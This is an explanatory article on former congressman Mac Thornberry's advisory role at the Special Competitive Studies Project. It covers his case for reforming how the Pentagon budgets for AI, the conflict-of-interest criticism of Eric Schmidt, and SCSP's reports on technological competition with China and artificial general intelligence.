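# Mac Thornberry's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project on AI and competition with China

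## Thornberry's route to the project and his role on its board

William "Mac" Thornberry is a Texas Republican who sat in the US House of Representatives from January 1995 to January 2021 and chaired its Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019. Since leaving Congress, he has advised the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that works on artificial intelligence, other new technologies and American competition with China. He sits on its small board of advisors under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The other members are Michèle Flournoy and Robert Work, both former senior Pentagon officials, and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. Thornberry has no executive role at SCSP, and its staff write the reports in which his name appears.

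Thornberry's relevant work in Congress was mostly on defence purchasing. The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon and drafts the House version of the yearly defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. In 2013 Thornberry began a long effort to reform acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon buys equipment and services. As the committee's chairman, he got reforms into law with the support of Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, and John McCain, who chaired the equivalent Senate committee. The measures Thornberry put at the centre of the 2016 defence bill encouraged experiments with new technology and competition among suppliers, and clarified who owns the intellectual property in what contractors build. In 2021 he argued for changing how the Pentagon pays for AI.

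### From a federal commission to a private project

Thornberry's connection with Schmidt is older than SCSP. The defence act for fiscal 2019, which Congress passed while Thornberry chaired the committee, set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary 15-member body. According to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, it was an independent body within the executive branch and had up to $10 million to spend. Its job was to review advances in AI and machine learning, considering both American competitiveness and ethics, and to recommend action to the president and Congress.

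Congressional leaders and two cabinet secretaries each had a share of the appointments to the commission. Thornberry used his pick on Schmidt on 14 November 2018, according to C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018). Smith picked Eric Horvitz of Microsoft the same day, and the two were the first members announced. Schmidt already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and was a technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He later became the commission's chair, with Work as vice chair. NSCAI lists Work as the nominee of Jack Reed, a Democratic senator.

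Two of the people who now sit with Thornberry at SCSP led the commission that his committee's bill helped create, and he had chosen one of them for it. These ties may not explain his seat on the board. No public document explains how Schmidt picked the SCSP board, and a technology think tank looking for a Republican who knew defence budgets would have shortlisted Thornberry anyway.

The commission made its first recommendations in March 2020, and Congress wrote most of them into the defence act for fiscal 2021. In a bipartisan gesture, Congress named the act after Thornberry, who was retiring. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI and called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission closed on 1 October 2021.

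Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. That month, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on and that Schmidt was committing his own money. The money comes through the fund named in that title, the Schmidt family's private foundation. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. In August 2026, SCSP's *Who We Are* page still listed at least eleven staff members who had worked for the commission, including the commission's chief of staff, general counsel and director of operations.

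EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group in Washington, calls SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. The phrase is hostile, but SCSP's leaders describe the project's origins in a similar way. In the preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that the project grew out of the commission "intellectually and organizationally" and that the commission had left "much unfinished business". They had come to think that getting AI right was only a beginning, because a group of technologies could matter as much to economic and military power. SCSP therefore took on a longer list of technologies, including biotechnology, new forms of energy and computing.

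The disclosure rules also changed, though less visibly. EPIC had sued the commission over its records, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and release documents under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that governs outside groups advising the government. A private foundation's board has no such duty, so what Thornberry says at SCSP board meetings can stay private. This is one reason his part in the project is hard to measure.

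SCSP's founders modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s to define the problems facing the United States early in the Cold War. Henry Kissinger directed the earlier project, which brought together people from industry, universities and government. Its papers became the book *Prospect for America*.

### What a board member does, and what the name on a report shows

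SCSP divides its work among six panels: technology platforms, economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. Each panel has its own advisers and publishes its own reports. By SCSP's count, between October 2021 and August 2022 the project held 4 board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, and its staff had over 400 further exchanges with people in business, government and universities. Four board meetings in that time were enough to steer the project but probably not to go through a long report line by line, and most of the consulting evidently happened outside the board.

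Bajraktari nonetheless praised the board's "intellectual leadership" at the front of the 2022 report and described the members' combined vision as the project's conceptual foundation. He gave each member a speciality. Work's was how technology changes war, Flournoy's was practical defence problems, and Thornberry's was a commitment to connecting large national security ideas to the interests of the American people. This is a chief executive thanking his board, so the praise needs some discounting, but the description of Thornberry suggests that SCSP valued him more as someone who could explain the case to voters and Congress than as a source of ideas about AI.

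On the next page of the same report, however, SCSP describes the text as the culmination of its staff's work and warns that not everyone it consulted may endorse the result. The warning covers hundreds of outside experts and does not single out the board, so it does not settle whether Thornberry endorsed the contents. Only Schmidt and Bajraktari signed the preface.

A reader can infer only a little about Thornberry's views from his name in an SCSP report. He has stayed on the board for years, and a former committee chairman who thought the whole project mistaken would presumably have left. It is therefore reasonable to assume he sympathizes with its premise that technological competition with China is the central problem of American strategy. His name does not show that he agrees with any particular recommendation or helped write it.

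It is safest to credit Thornberry with a view only if he wrote it, signed it or said it. When he signed an article with other people, he endorsed its argument, though someone else may have thought of it first. Views in staff reports belong to SCSP unless Thornberry has also expressed them in his own name. This applies to the national reports on competition with China and to Offset-X, SCSP's strategy for using technology to counter China's military strengths.

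### The record of appearances

SCSP still listed Thornberry on its board in August 2026, and there is no sign that he has left since. He was very probably still a member in December 2026.

Apart from podcast recordings, the public record contains one confirmed instance of Thornberry speaking for SCSP. On 3 June 2024 he and Bajraktari met a small group of defence reporters at SCSP's new office to discuss a report the project was releasing. The transcript, Defense Writers Group's *The Honorable Mac Thornberry, Ylli Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project* (2024), begins with the moderator asking what grand strategy could halt the "axis of disrupters", the report's term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Bajraktari answered first and introduced Thornberry as a member of the board.

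Thornberry's colleagues have been more visible in public than he has. The transcript in Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022) lists Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari as the speakers at the press launch of SCSP's first report on 12 September 2022. Work told reporters there that the country "simply must win" the technological contest with China. A year later SCSP held a day-long summit at a Washington hotel with senators, foreign officials and the heads of technology companies. SCSP's *Summit Agenda* lists a keynote by Schmidt and a panel on AI in the Middle East moderated by Schadlow, but it does not list Thornberry.

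The pattern holds at SCSP's defence conference, where one might most expect a former Armed Services chairman to speak. Work and Flournoy shared a session there in June 2025 with Joe Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The sessions posted for the May 2026 edition on SCSP's *America at 300* page do not include Thornberry. SCSP's *Global Emerging Technology Summit* page describes the panels at the project's 2022 summit without naming the speakers, so it does not show whether he took part. He may well have spoken at smaller gatherings that left no trace online. Board members advise the staff and the chair, so he could be an attentive adviser even if he rarely speaks in public, but the record does not show whether he is.

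### Schmidt's investments and Thornberry's directorships

The main criticism of SCSP's leadership concerns Eric Schmidt's investments. In October 2022 CNBC's Eamon Javers published *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*, about Schmidt's stakes in AI start-ups during his time at the commission. A week later Kate Kaye of Protocol reported on federal contractors backed by Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. On 13 December Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised both reports with the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

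Warren argued that Schmidt had a "clear conflict of interest" because he chaired a commission that urged the government to spend far more on AI while he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. She said the commission's advice had influenced legislation. The Senate's version of the next defence bill set aside $75 million to carry out its recommendations, and Schmidt himself said the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". She also pointed to some of the companies' ties to the Pentagon. The Air Force had picked Rebellion Defense, in which Innovation Endeavors had invested, as eligible for up to $950 million in contracts on a battle management system. Duality Technologies, another of the firm's investments, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA while Schmidt still chaired the commission.

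In Schmidt's favour, according to Warren's letter, he had told the government about his personal stake in Beacon, the freight logistics company that CNBC had used as its example and that uses AI. But the public learned of the link to his advisory work only in 2022. On this evidence, the complaint is strongest on secrecy and the appearance of self-interest. Warren did not show that Schmidt broke a rule. She asked the Pentagon whether it had granted him any waivers and whether it had known about the investments.

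Later critics applied the complaint more directly to SCSP. After the 2022 report came out, John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar, told the trade publication EE Times that anyone advising officials should disclose financial interests, "present or future", related to their recommendations. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report* reproduces his remarks. In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, charged in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that Schmidt had pursued business ties with the Chinese industry he was warning about.

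All of this was aimed at Schmidt. Warren's letter does not mention Thornberry, whose only part in the matter is having put Schmidt on the commission in 2018, when the Alphabet connection was public knowledge. But Pelissero's standard applies to anyone who advises officials, and Thornberry has company roles of his own. His biography at the consultancy where he is a principal, WestExec's *The Honorable Mac Thornberry*, lists three directorships:

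- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting and technology firm that works mainly for the US government
- CAE USA, which sells training and simulators to the military
- Fortinet Federal, the arm of a cybersecurity company that serves federal agencies

All three sell to the government, and at least some of them could get more business if the Pentagon bought software and AI faster. But the timing makes it harder to attribute Thornberry's views to these ties alone. He joined the Booz Allen board in March 2024, after publishing his 2021 and 2023 arguments about military AI and three months before the press briefing at SCSP's office. He had been pressing for quicker, more competitive purchasing since 2013, when he was a congressman and held none of these posts.

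In October 2022 Thornberry joined the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt had once chaired. Warren wrote in her letter that members of Pentagon advisory committees must report their financial interests and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from matters that could affect those interests. The federal rules she cited do not cover advice to a private project such as SCSP, so readers who want to weigh Thornberry's views against his directorships have to compare the two themselves.

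## His 2021 case for changing how the Pentagon pays for AI

Thornberry gave the fullest statement of the position he brought to SCSP in *How Congress must reform its budget process to compete against China*, an opinion article published in The Hill a few months before the project existed. It came out between 14 June 2021, when NATO leaders issued the summit statement it quotes, and 2 July, when Eric Lofgren, who blogs about defence purchasing, commented on it. Thornberry reposted the text on a personal website on 9 July.

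The Biden administration had just asked Congress for a record $112 billion for defence research and development. Thornberry, a former committee chairman, welcomed the increase but argued that more money alone would not keep the United States competitive with China, because the process for allocating it was too slow for a technology like AI. In the article, he picked four budget recommendations from NSCAI's very long final report and explained why he thought Congress should act on them at once.

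Thornberry made the same case in an interview with Mark Valentine, who ran Scale AI's federal business. Scale AI published the interview, *Building a Framework to Accelerate the Adoption of AI for National Security*, on 6 October 2021, the day after Schmidt announced SCSP. They probably recorded it a little earlier, since Valentine placed the conversation around the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Thornberry said that a two-year budget cycle "is just not going to cut it" when technology and adversaries move so fast. He partly blamed Congress, which he said passes budgets late and likes to decide exactly how the Pentagon spends each sum.

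When Valentine asked which of NSCAI's recommendations the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies most urgently needed to carry out, Thornberry chose getting their data and computer systems ready for AI, rather than budget reform. When Valentine asked about Congress, Thornberry warned that the Pentagon could update those systems only if Congress stopped taking money from its IT budget.

### From a working prototype to production money

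The process Thornberry wanted to change is called planning, programming, budgeting and execution, or PPBE. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, introduced the original version in 1961. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) describes four phases:

- **Planning.** Civilian and military officials turn national strategy into priorities and issue guidance to the armed services.
- **Programming.** Each service spends at least a year building a five-year plan for its people, equipment and forces.
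- **Budgeting.** The Pentagon turns the plan into a detailed request for one fiscal year. The president's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday in February, and the fiscal year starts on 1 October.
- **Execution.** The Pentagon spends what Congress has approved and reviews the results.

The Pentagon works on several budget cycles at once. While it builds its plan for fiscal 2027, it may also be finishing the 2026 request, defending the 2025 budget in Congress and spending money from 2024.

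In *Can We Buy Like We Talk?*, a chapter in a book on defence budgeting, Thornberry (2023) describes the "valley of death" as the gap, often lasting years, between the money a company gets to develop a product and the production money in the Pentagon's five-year request. Few companies can keep paying their staff during that gap, and a small company can run out of money.

Suppose a small firm has built AI software that finds vehicles in drone video, and the software passes an Army trial in June 2021. The firm is imaginary, but the time intervals in this example come from the commission's account of a typical cycle.

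| Date | The budget process | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Congress is considering the 2022 budget, and the Army has almost finished its plan for 2023 | The trial succeeds, but neither budget has money for production |
| Summer 2021 to summer 2022 | The Army builds its plan for 2024 | The firm needs an Army office to sponsor it |
| Late summer 2022 | The Army submits detailed estimates to the Pentagon's budget office | The software has to survive the review |
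| February 2023 | The president's budget is due in Congress | The request includes the software, but the firm cannot be sure of a sale |
| October 2023 | Fiscal 2024 begins | Production money is possible for the first time, 28 months after the trial |
| January 2024 or later | Congress passes the full-year budget late | The wait reaches at least 31 months |

The last row is more typical than the one above it. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps existing programmes going and generally bars new ones. According to Thornberry's chapter, the Pentagon had started all but one of the previous 26 fiscal years under a stopgap. The commission found that these delays typically hold up spending for about a quarter of the year, and sometimes longer.

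The firm in the example is also fairly lucky, because the commission reported that an issue often takes two years, and sometimes four or more, to get through the whole process. There are two shortcuts, though a small supplier without influential contacts would be unwise to count on either. Senior leaders can add something late if they all agree that it matters, which might get the firm into the 2023 budget and cut the wait to 16 months. The Pentagon can also "reprogram" money from one purpose to another during the year, but this can take many months, the law limits the amounts, and larger shifts need the approval of the congressional defence committees.

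The commission credited the process with making leaders consider costs over several years, giving many offices a hearing and producing detailed public explanations of what the Pentagon wants to buy. These strengths are useful when buying an aircraft carrier. The commission's witnesses disagreed about which part of the process was at fault. Some thought the trouble began in the planning phase, which can produce programmes that will never fit the likely budget and so need constant changes later.

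### How the four recommendations would help the firm

The dedicated AI fund would help soonest. NSCAI wanted Congress to give $200 million to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who could fund promising AI without waiting for one of the services to adopt it. If the fund had existed in June 2021, the undersecretary could have kept the imaginary firm in business while the Army decided whether to buy. Thornberry called the fund a stopgap, and its size fits that description. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* recommends $8 billion for defence AI research in the next line, and $200 million was less than 0.2% of the research request Thornberry had welcomed. The Army would still have needed its own money to buy the software in quantity.

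Congress normally approves money programme by programme. Under NSCAI's portfolio pilot, an Army manager might instead oversee a group of related tools for analysing drone video. If the firm's software outperformed one of them, the manager could drop the weaker tool and pay the firm in the same year. Under the arrangement described in Thornberry's later chapter, the manager would not need Congress's approval for each purchase but would have to report every one. If the portfolio had money to spare and the manager were willing to cancel something, the 28 months could at best shrink to the time needed to sign a contract.

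The single appropriation for software deals with a different obstacle, which is that Congress provides separate money for research, procurement and operations. Pentagon officials call these "colors of money". AI software does not fit them well, because developers keep retraining and correcting it after soldiers start using it. The Army might pay for the firm's trial out of research money, then need procurement money to buy the software and operations money to maintain it. A single account would cover all three, building on an existing trial called Budget Activity 8. Thornberry also backed exempting the account from the usual planning and programming. This is the most radical part of the article, since the firm would no longer have to wait the year or more that the Army spends on its five-year plan.

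Mission-focused budgeting would help the firm only if it was working on the problem the military chose. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, would work with at least one combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations, to choose one operational problem. The Pentagon could then move money between the services to solve it. If the problem were finding vehicles from the air, for example, the Air Force's money could pay for software that the Army had tested, but the firm would not benefit if the problem were detecting submarines.

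None of the four would make Congress pass its budgets on time, which Thornberry treated in 2023 as a separate reform.

### The comparison with China

Thornberry wrote that China "does not have this problem" and gains an advantage by mobilising the whole country's resources through civil-military fusion, its policy of putting civilian companies and research to military use. In the Scale AI interview he said that China's authoritarian government can direct private companies or take what it wants from them, whereas the US government has to persuade companies to work with it, and they can make their money elsewhere if it is too slow and difficult a customer. He did not want to copy China's system, and he said he worried less about what China could do to Americans than about what Americans did to themselves.

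The point about companies is convincing, but the claim about budgets needs more support, because a government can have great power over industry and still run a slow budget. Hudson Institute's *The Pentagon Needs Budget Agility to Compete with China* supplies some of that support. China's military budget rolls from one year into the next and comes in blocks that can pay for several things, while American managers often cannot move money out of a failing programme for more than two years. The PPBE commission is more cautious in its comparison of the two countries. It lists China's planning period as five years, "sometimes longer", against five for the United States, and notes that lower-level Chinese officials have some freedom to adjust spending, though the details are unclear. China may well be faster, but the claim that it "does not have this problem" is too strong.

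Thornberry attached two conditions to the extra flexibility. He said all funding decisions should be fully transparent to Congress so it can oversee them, and the Pentagon and Congress should agree on measures of effectiveness that show a return on the money. He did not say what the measures should be, or whether Congress should learn of a decision before or after the Pentagon spent the money.

### What became of the recommendations

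Congress began with pilots and studies. According to the *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) from Rep. Moulton's office, the defence act for fiscal 2022 set up a "mission management" pilot to test other ways of buying what urgent missions need. The pilot resembles the mission budgeting Thornberry supported, although testing ways of buying does not necessarily let money move between services. The act also created a pilot to get innovative technologies into use faster.

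The same act set up the Commission on PPBE Reform, which worked for two years and held more than 400 interviews. The commission agreed with much of Thornberry's diagnosis and proposed replacing PPBE with a new system. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 28 recommendations and reported that the commission's chair, Robert Hale, estimated that carrying them all out could take up to five years. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, praised the commission's work but, as Breaking Defense noted, did not back any particular recommendation.

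The single appropriation for software has made slow progress. C4ISRNET's *Who will lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2021) reported that NSCAI wanted it in place by fiscal 2023 and that Congress had already supported the Pentagon's smaller software pilot. In March 2025, McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin were still asking for an end to all restrictions on software funding in *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*. SCSP's staff revived the idea in a broader form in their *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, which proposes a new military command with a "colorless" innovation budget. This proposal is close to what Thornberry supported in 2021.

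The AI fund has the least evidence of follow-up. In 2023 Thornberry described money to bridge the valley of death as an idea "gaining traction" in the Pentagon and Congress, which suggests no one had yet created the fund on the scale NSCAI wanted.

Portfolio management has progressed furthest. A Pentagon memo described by the Council on Foreign Relations created "portfolio acquisition executives", who oversee several programmes and can move money between them. Congress also put large changes to military purchasing into the defence act for fiscal 2026. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's summary of its next bill calls these changes "generational".

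Field compared the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 act in July 2026 and found their new reforms more modest, but two House proposals are close to what Thornberry wanted. One would let portfolio executives shift up to 10% of their research budgets into procurement, so they could start buying a prototype that worked. An executive with that power could have helped the imaginary firm in the year of its trial. The other would let the Pentagon pay for software throughout its life from various existing appropriations. This would ease the "colors of money" problem without creating the single account NSCAI had in mind.

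In Acquisition Talk's *Mac Thornberry backs NSCAI recommendations on budget reform* (2021), Lofgren agreed with Thornberry but predicted political trouble, because politicians like detailed budgets that show which districts and contractors will benefit. He thought the practical difficulties might be harder still, including sincere disbelief among long-time insiders. Funding remained a weak point after the 2026 reforms. War on the Rocks (2025) warned that the whole effort could fail if the Pentagon did not request money in the right way for fiscal 2027 or if the committees that write the spending bills did not agree.

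Flexibility can also work against AI. Another War on the Rocks article argued in mid-2026 that money is protected from competing priorities only when someone directly specifies what it is for. An official who can move money into AI software can also move it out, so a general portfolio would not protect AI funding as NSCAI's dedicated fund would have.

The Pentagon also does not always use the freedom it already has. Thornberry admitted in 2023 that while some officials made good use of the purchasing reforms he had helped pass as chairman, many kept buying the traditional way. Field found lawmakers making the same complaint three years later. This reluctance weakens the 2021 article's case somewhat, because a cautious manager with a flexible budget may still buy what the office bought last year.

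### Whether faster buying makes military AI costlier and less safe

The most serious criticism of the recent reforms comes from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice and Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, both policy research organisations. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), they examined the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 before Congress agreed on a final act. They did not discuss Thornberry.

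Toh and Gledhill's concern about cost starts with certified pricing data, which contractors must vouch for as accurate, complete and current. The Pentagon can normally demand this data once a contract reaches $2 million, and both bills would raise that threshold to $10 million. Products that count as "commercial" are exempt at any price, and the Senate bill would treat everything sold by "nontraditional" contractors as commercial, even software they heavily customised for the military. Only a few companies sell the most advanced AI models, so officials would have little to compare a price with. One example they give of poor price checks is the Pentagon inspector general's finding that Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser.

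On safety, they objected to a Senate proposal for a looser testing process that would rely heavily on companies to test their own products. They also criticised the wider use of "other transactions", agreements that avoid many normal purchasing rules. These awards grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In 2018 the Army used one worth up to $22 billion to have Microsoft develop augmented-reality headsets. In 2022 the inspector general found that officials had still not defined how satisfied users had to be with the headset. By 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion and had no effective prototype.

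Reformers reply that delay is harmful too. The Atlantic Council argues that much of today's innovation comes from commercial technology and smaller companies, and that this innovation does little to deter a war unless the Pentagon can get it to soldiers faster. Toh and Gledhill answer that there is little evidence that pricing data or testing causes the delays. They cite a 2022 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts do not require certified data.

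Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different rules. The imaginary firm waits 28 months for Congress and the Army to provide money, and spends none of that time on pricing data or safety tests. Congress could adopt all four recommendations Thornberry backed without changing the pricing and testing rules. The objection applies more strongly to his 2023 chapter, which also called for lighter regulation of nontraditional suppliers and a willingness to field a "70 percent solution" instead of waiting years for a perfect one.

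His condition about agreed measures matters in cases like the headset. If the Army and Congress had settled in 2018 what soldiers needed from the device, the Army would have had grounds to change course or stop much sooner. Transparency is a weaker protection, because Congress can see every payment and still not know whether the price is fair, and reports that arrive after a purchase come too late to prevent it. Toh and Gledhill objected to a provision in the Senate bill that would let the Pentagon tell Congress about certain large agreements when it made them instead of 30 days before. The bills of July 2026, however, would strengthen oversight in some ways. The Senate's included provisions to strengthen testing, and one proposal would make the Pentagon report other transactions publicly, as it does ordinary contracts.

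## The project's reports on competition with China, 2022 to 2024

SCSP published two general reports on competition with China in its first three years. Both list Thornberry on the board, but SCSP's staff wrote them and he signed neither. The first, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (September 2022), argued that the rivalry with China centres on a group of new technologies, and that the years from 2025 to 2030 would settle who led in them.

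The argument depends on digital networks and platforms usually becoming more useful and harder to leave as more people join them. Companies that spread early therefore tend to keep their customers, and the government behind them gains influence over countries that rely on them. SCSP thought China had understood the strategic value of spreading its technology while many Americans still saw it as ordinary commerce. Its favourite example was fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. Chinese companies were on their way to controlling the hardware in much of the world before the US government reacted, and the United States had no alternative ready to sell.

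SCSP's staff gave several reasons for choosing 2025 to 2030. They argued that China's military and economic plans had to succeed within the decade, because its population and economy would then start to weigh on it, and that leaders who thought they were losing their chance might take bigger risks. Countries would also be choosing their platforms for AI, biotechnology and new forms of energy in those years, while Europe and China wrote the rules. Finally, a new presidential term would begin in 2025, with only one full congressional cycle before it. That last reason explains when Washington could usefully act, but is irrelevant to whether the contest will be over by 2030.

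### What losing would mean

In SCSP's scenario of an American defeat, China captures trillions of dollars from the new technologies, along with most of the jobs, and Chinese companies replace American ones in cloud computing, social media and internet search. Countries that depend on Chinese networks, including some American allies, become unwilling to oppose China in a crisis. More governments copy China's surveillance and censorship.

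In the military part of the scenario, which is the worst, China annexes Taiwan and then cuts off supplies of rare earth minerals and advanced chips. SCSP put Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at 92% and predicted that losing that supply would cripple the American armed forces and push the United States into a depression.

SCSP called a losing scenario "plausible" without estimating how likely it was. In one part of the scenario, the United States loses Taiwan's chips, which could happen through an invasion or blockade that China could attempt without leading in AI. The loss of markets and influence follows much more directly from the argument about platforms, so it is better evidence for treating technology as the centre of the rivalry.

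### The rules SCSP proposed for AI

The 2022 report has a chapter on AI governance, which SCSP treated as part of the competition with China. Its staff thought that too little regulation would let AI hurt people and provoke a backlash, and that too much would drive away investment.

Most of the risks they listed were already familiar in 2022. They worried about biased decisions on jobs, home loans and health care, about facial recognition, about software that infers private facts from harmless-looking data, and about disinformation on social media. Their most forward-looking concern was that several AI systems and many people might interact in ways nobody had studied. The chapter does not cover AI that people might be unable to control.

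SCSP proposed four principles:

- regulate AI by sector, since the risks depend on how people use it
- rely mainly on existing regulators, with more staff and expertise
- concentrate on uses that could do major harm
- make more use of tools other than regulation, such as voluntary standards and independent audits

American law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, whether or not they used AI. SCSP wanted people harmed by other high-risk systems to have a similar right to learn why and to appeal. It also called for a federal privacy law and for targeted limits on facial recognition instead of a ban.

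SCSP's staff feared that the European Union's planned AI law would burden small companies. They cited an estimate that a business might need $400,000 just to set up the required quality controls. The estimate came from a study sponsored by the European Commission, but SCSP took it from an article by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

Sector-by-sector regulation makes sense for an AI system that reads medical scans, because a medical regulator knows what a dangerous mistake looks like. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, credit and the law in the same conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the report. SCSP wanted regulators to share what they learned, and cited as an example the coordination of AI research that Congress had ordered in the defence act named after Thornberry, but sharing lessons would not settle which regulator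 is responsible for a general-purpose system.

### Thornberry and the public case

On the first episode of SCSP's podcast, Thornberry spoke about the speciality for which Bajraktari had praised him in the 2022 report. According to SCSP's *NatSec Tech Episode One*, he and the host, Jeanne Meserve, discussed "how to connect big national security interests to the American people". A post on Thornberry's website, *NatSec Tech* (4 January 2023), describes the episode in almost the same sentence.

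The recording lasts 26 minutes, and neither page has a transcript. The description gives the topic but not what Thornberry argued. It still makes Bajraktari's praise a little more informative, since SCSP chose Thornberry to open the series and gave him this subject instead of defence budgets, on which he was the obvious expert.

In 2022, the project's staff had written that losing the competition with China would change daily life in ways "impossible to ignore" and had warned of a world in which China could "turn off the technology tap". Thornberry may have used similar examples, or he may have focused on American failings, as he had in the Scale AI interview.

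### The turn to artificial general intelligence

The second report, *Vision for Competitiveness*, is dated May 2024, and Thornberry and Bajraktari discussed it with reporters on 3 June. SCSP's staff modelled it on NSC-68, the secret government paper of 1950 that set out the case for containing the Soviet Union. They now described four opponents, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They considered carrying on as before and withdrawing from the world, but chose a third course, mobilising the technology, economies and armed forces of the United States and its allies.

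The larger change was in the attention the reports gave to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition. SCSP said some people set the threshold at the point where one or more AI models could handle virtually all tasks, drawing on knowledge that "exceeds all of humanity". Its 2022 chapter on governance had not mentioned AGI. By 2024 the staff expected steady progress towards it, not necessarily a single breakthrough. They expected models to be able to take in more information at once, which would work as a kind of memory, to use tools such as web browsers and programming software, and to make plans and carry them out.

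SCSP asked the government to set up a task force with members from Congress, the executive branch, industry, universities and civil society. It would have four jobs:

- assess how close the United States and its adversaries are to AGI, and what stands in the way
- plan for the effects on work, education, society and international politics
- propose policies to prevent misuse and keep AGI in line with American law and democratic values
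- work with allies on research, standards and governance

SCSP attached no budget or deadline to the proposal. Its staff wanted the United States to "proactively accelerate and address" AGI, but these two aims can conflict. If the task force found a system dangerous, addressing the problem might mean slowing down. The staff seemed to favour acceleration, since they wrote that discussion of AGI should not "predominantly focus on the risks".

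They did recognise risks that the 2022 chapter had left out. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. SCSP also warned in a footnote that unstable interactions between AI agents from different developers could have "catastrophic" consequences. It expected companies' terms of service to forbid these agents from interacting, at least at first. This safeguard is weak because a company can enforce its terms only if it notices a violation.

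The idea for the task force fairly clearly came from *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, rather than from Thornberry. SCSP traced part of its remit to the book, which had called for a national commission on AI. Thornberry has made no known statement on AGI. He helped present the report, so he was presumably comfortable with its general direction, but that is weak evidence of his view on a task force that takes up two of the report's pages.

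Thornberry's views are much closer to the report's on money. SCSP complained that federal budgeting was slow, as he had in 2021. Many others had made the same complaint, including the PPBE commission that SCSP cites, so the overlap does not necessarily show influence.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In 2022 SCSP judged that the United States had a "small lead" in AI and that China was catching up quickly. As of December 2026, the United States still leads. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and are some months behind.

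A few months is a short lead in time, but AI has improved so fast that it can make a noticeable difference to what a model can do. Besides models, SCSP considered talent, data, computer hardware, algorithms, applications and the work of fitting them together. A country could be ahead in models while its rival used AI more widely. On models, at least, SCSP was right about who led and right that China would stay close. It did not predict that China would overtake the United States by 2026, so the American lead does not prove it wrong.

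The 2024 report was less accurate about open models. SCSP correctly expected them to stay behind the best proprietary ones, because developers would struggle to pay for the same scale. But it described open-source technology as a competitive advantage of the American system, and China now leads in open models. By SCSP's own reasoning this should be worrying, since a cheap model that anyone can download and adapt is a good way to spread a platform early.

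By 2024, SCSP's staff thought the forecast about China's economy looked sound. They pointed to a property crisis and a shrinking population, and thought China might never become the world's largest economy. The broader prediction was that the contest between free and authoritarian societies would be settled by the end of the decade, which is still four years away.

### Whether the race is real, and worth running

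Talk of an approaching war with China can help sell military technology that hasn't been shown to work. An official who expects to fight within a few years may buy an unproven drone because waiting for better evidence seems more dangerous. Schmidt's investments make this concern about SCSP harder to dismiss, although he could still be right about the threat.

In 2022, SCSP staff wrote that the PLA was building the ability to invade Taiwan, should China's leaders decide to do so this decade, but they did not predict an imminent war. According to the headline of a news story they cited, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, saw "No Near-term Intent to Invade". Many of their proposals, such as a privacy law and training for chip workers, would not lead to any weapons sales.

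The objection is stronger against the reports' urgency. In both reports, SCSP argued that a weakening economy could make China more aggressive. A strong economy would hardly have reassured the staff either, since it would give China more to spend on technology and weapons. It is hard to think of economic news from China that would have led them to advise patience, which makes their deadline less persuasive.

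Emily de La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, criticized the race framing on different grounds. She told a Senate committee in July 2025 that China was winning "because it isn't racing". In her account, Beijing uses its ties to the global economy to acquire advanced technology at low cost and low risk, then concentrates on applying it at scale. She argued that an American lead in invention would not stop this, and that the United States should block China's access and build more at home.

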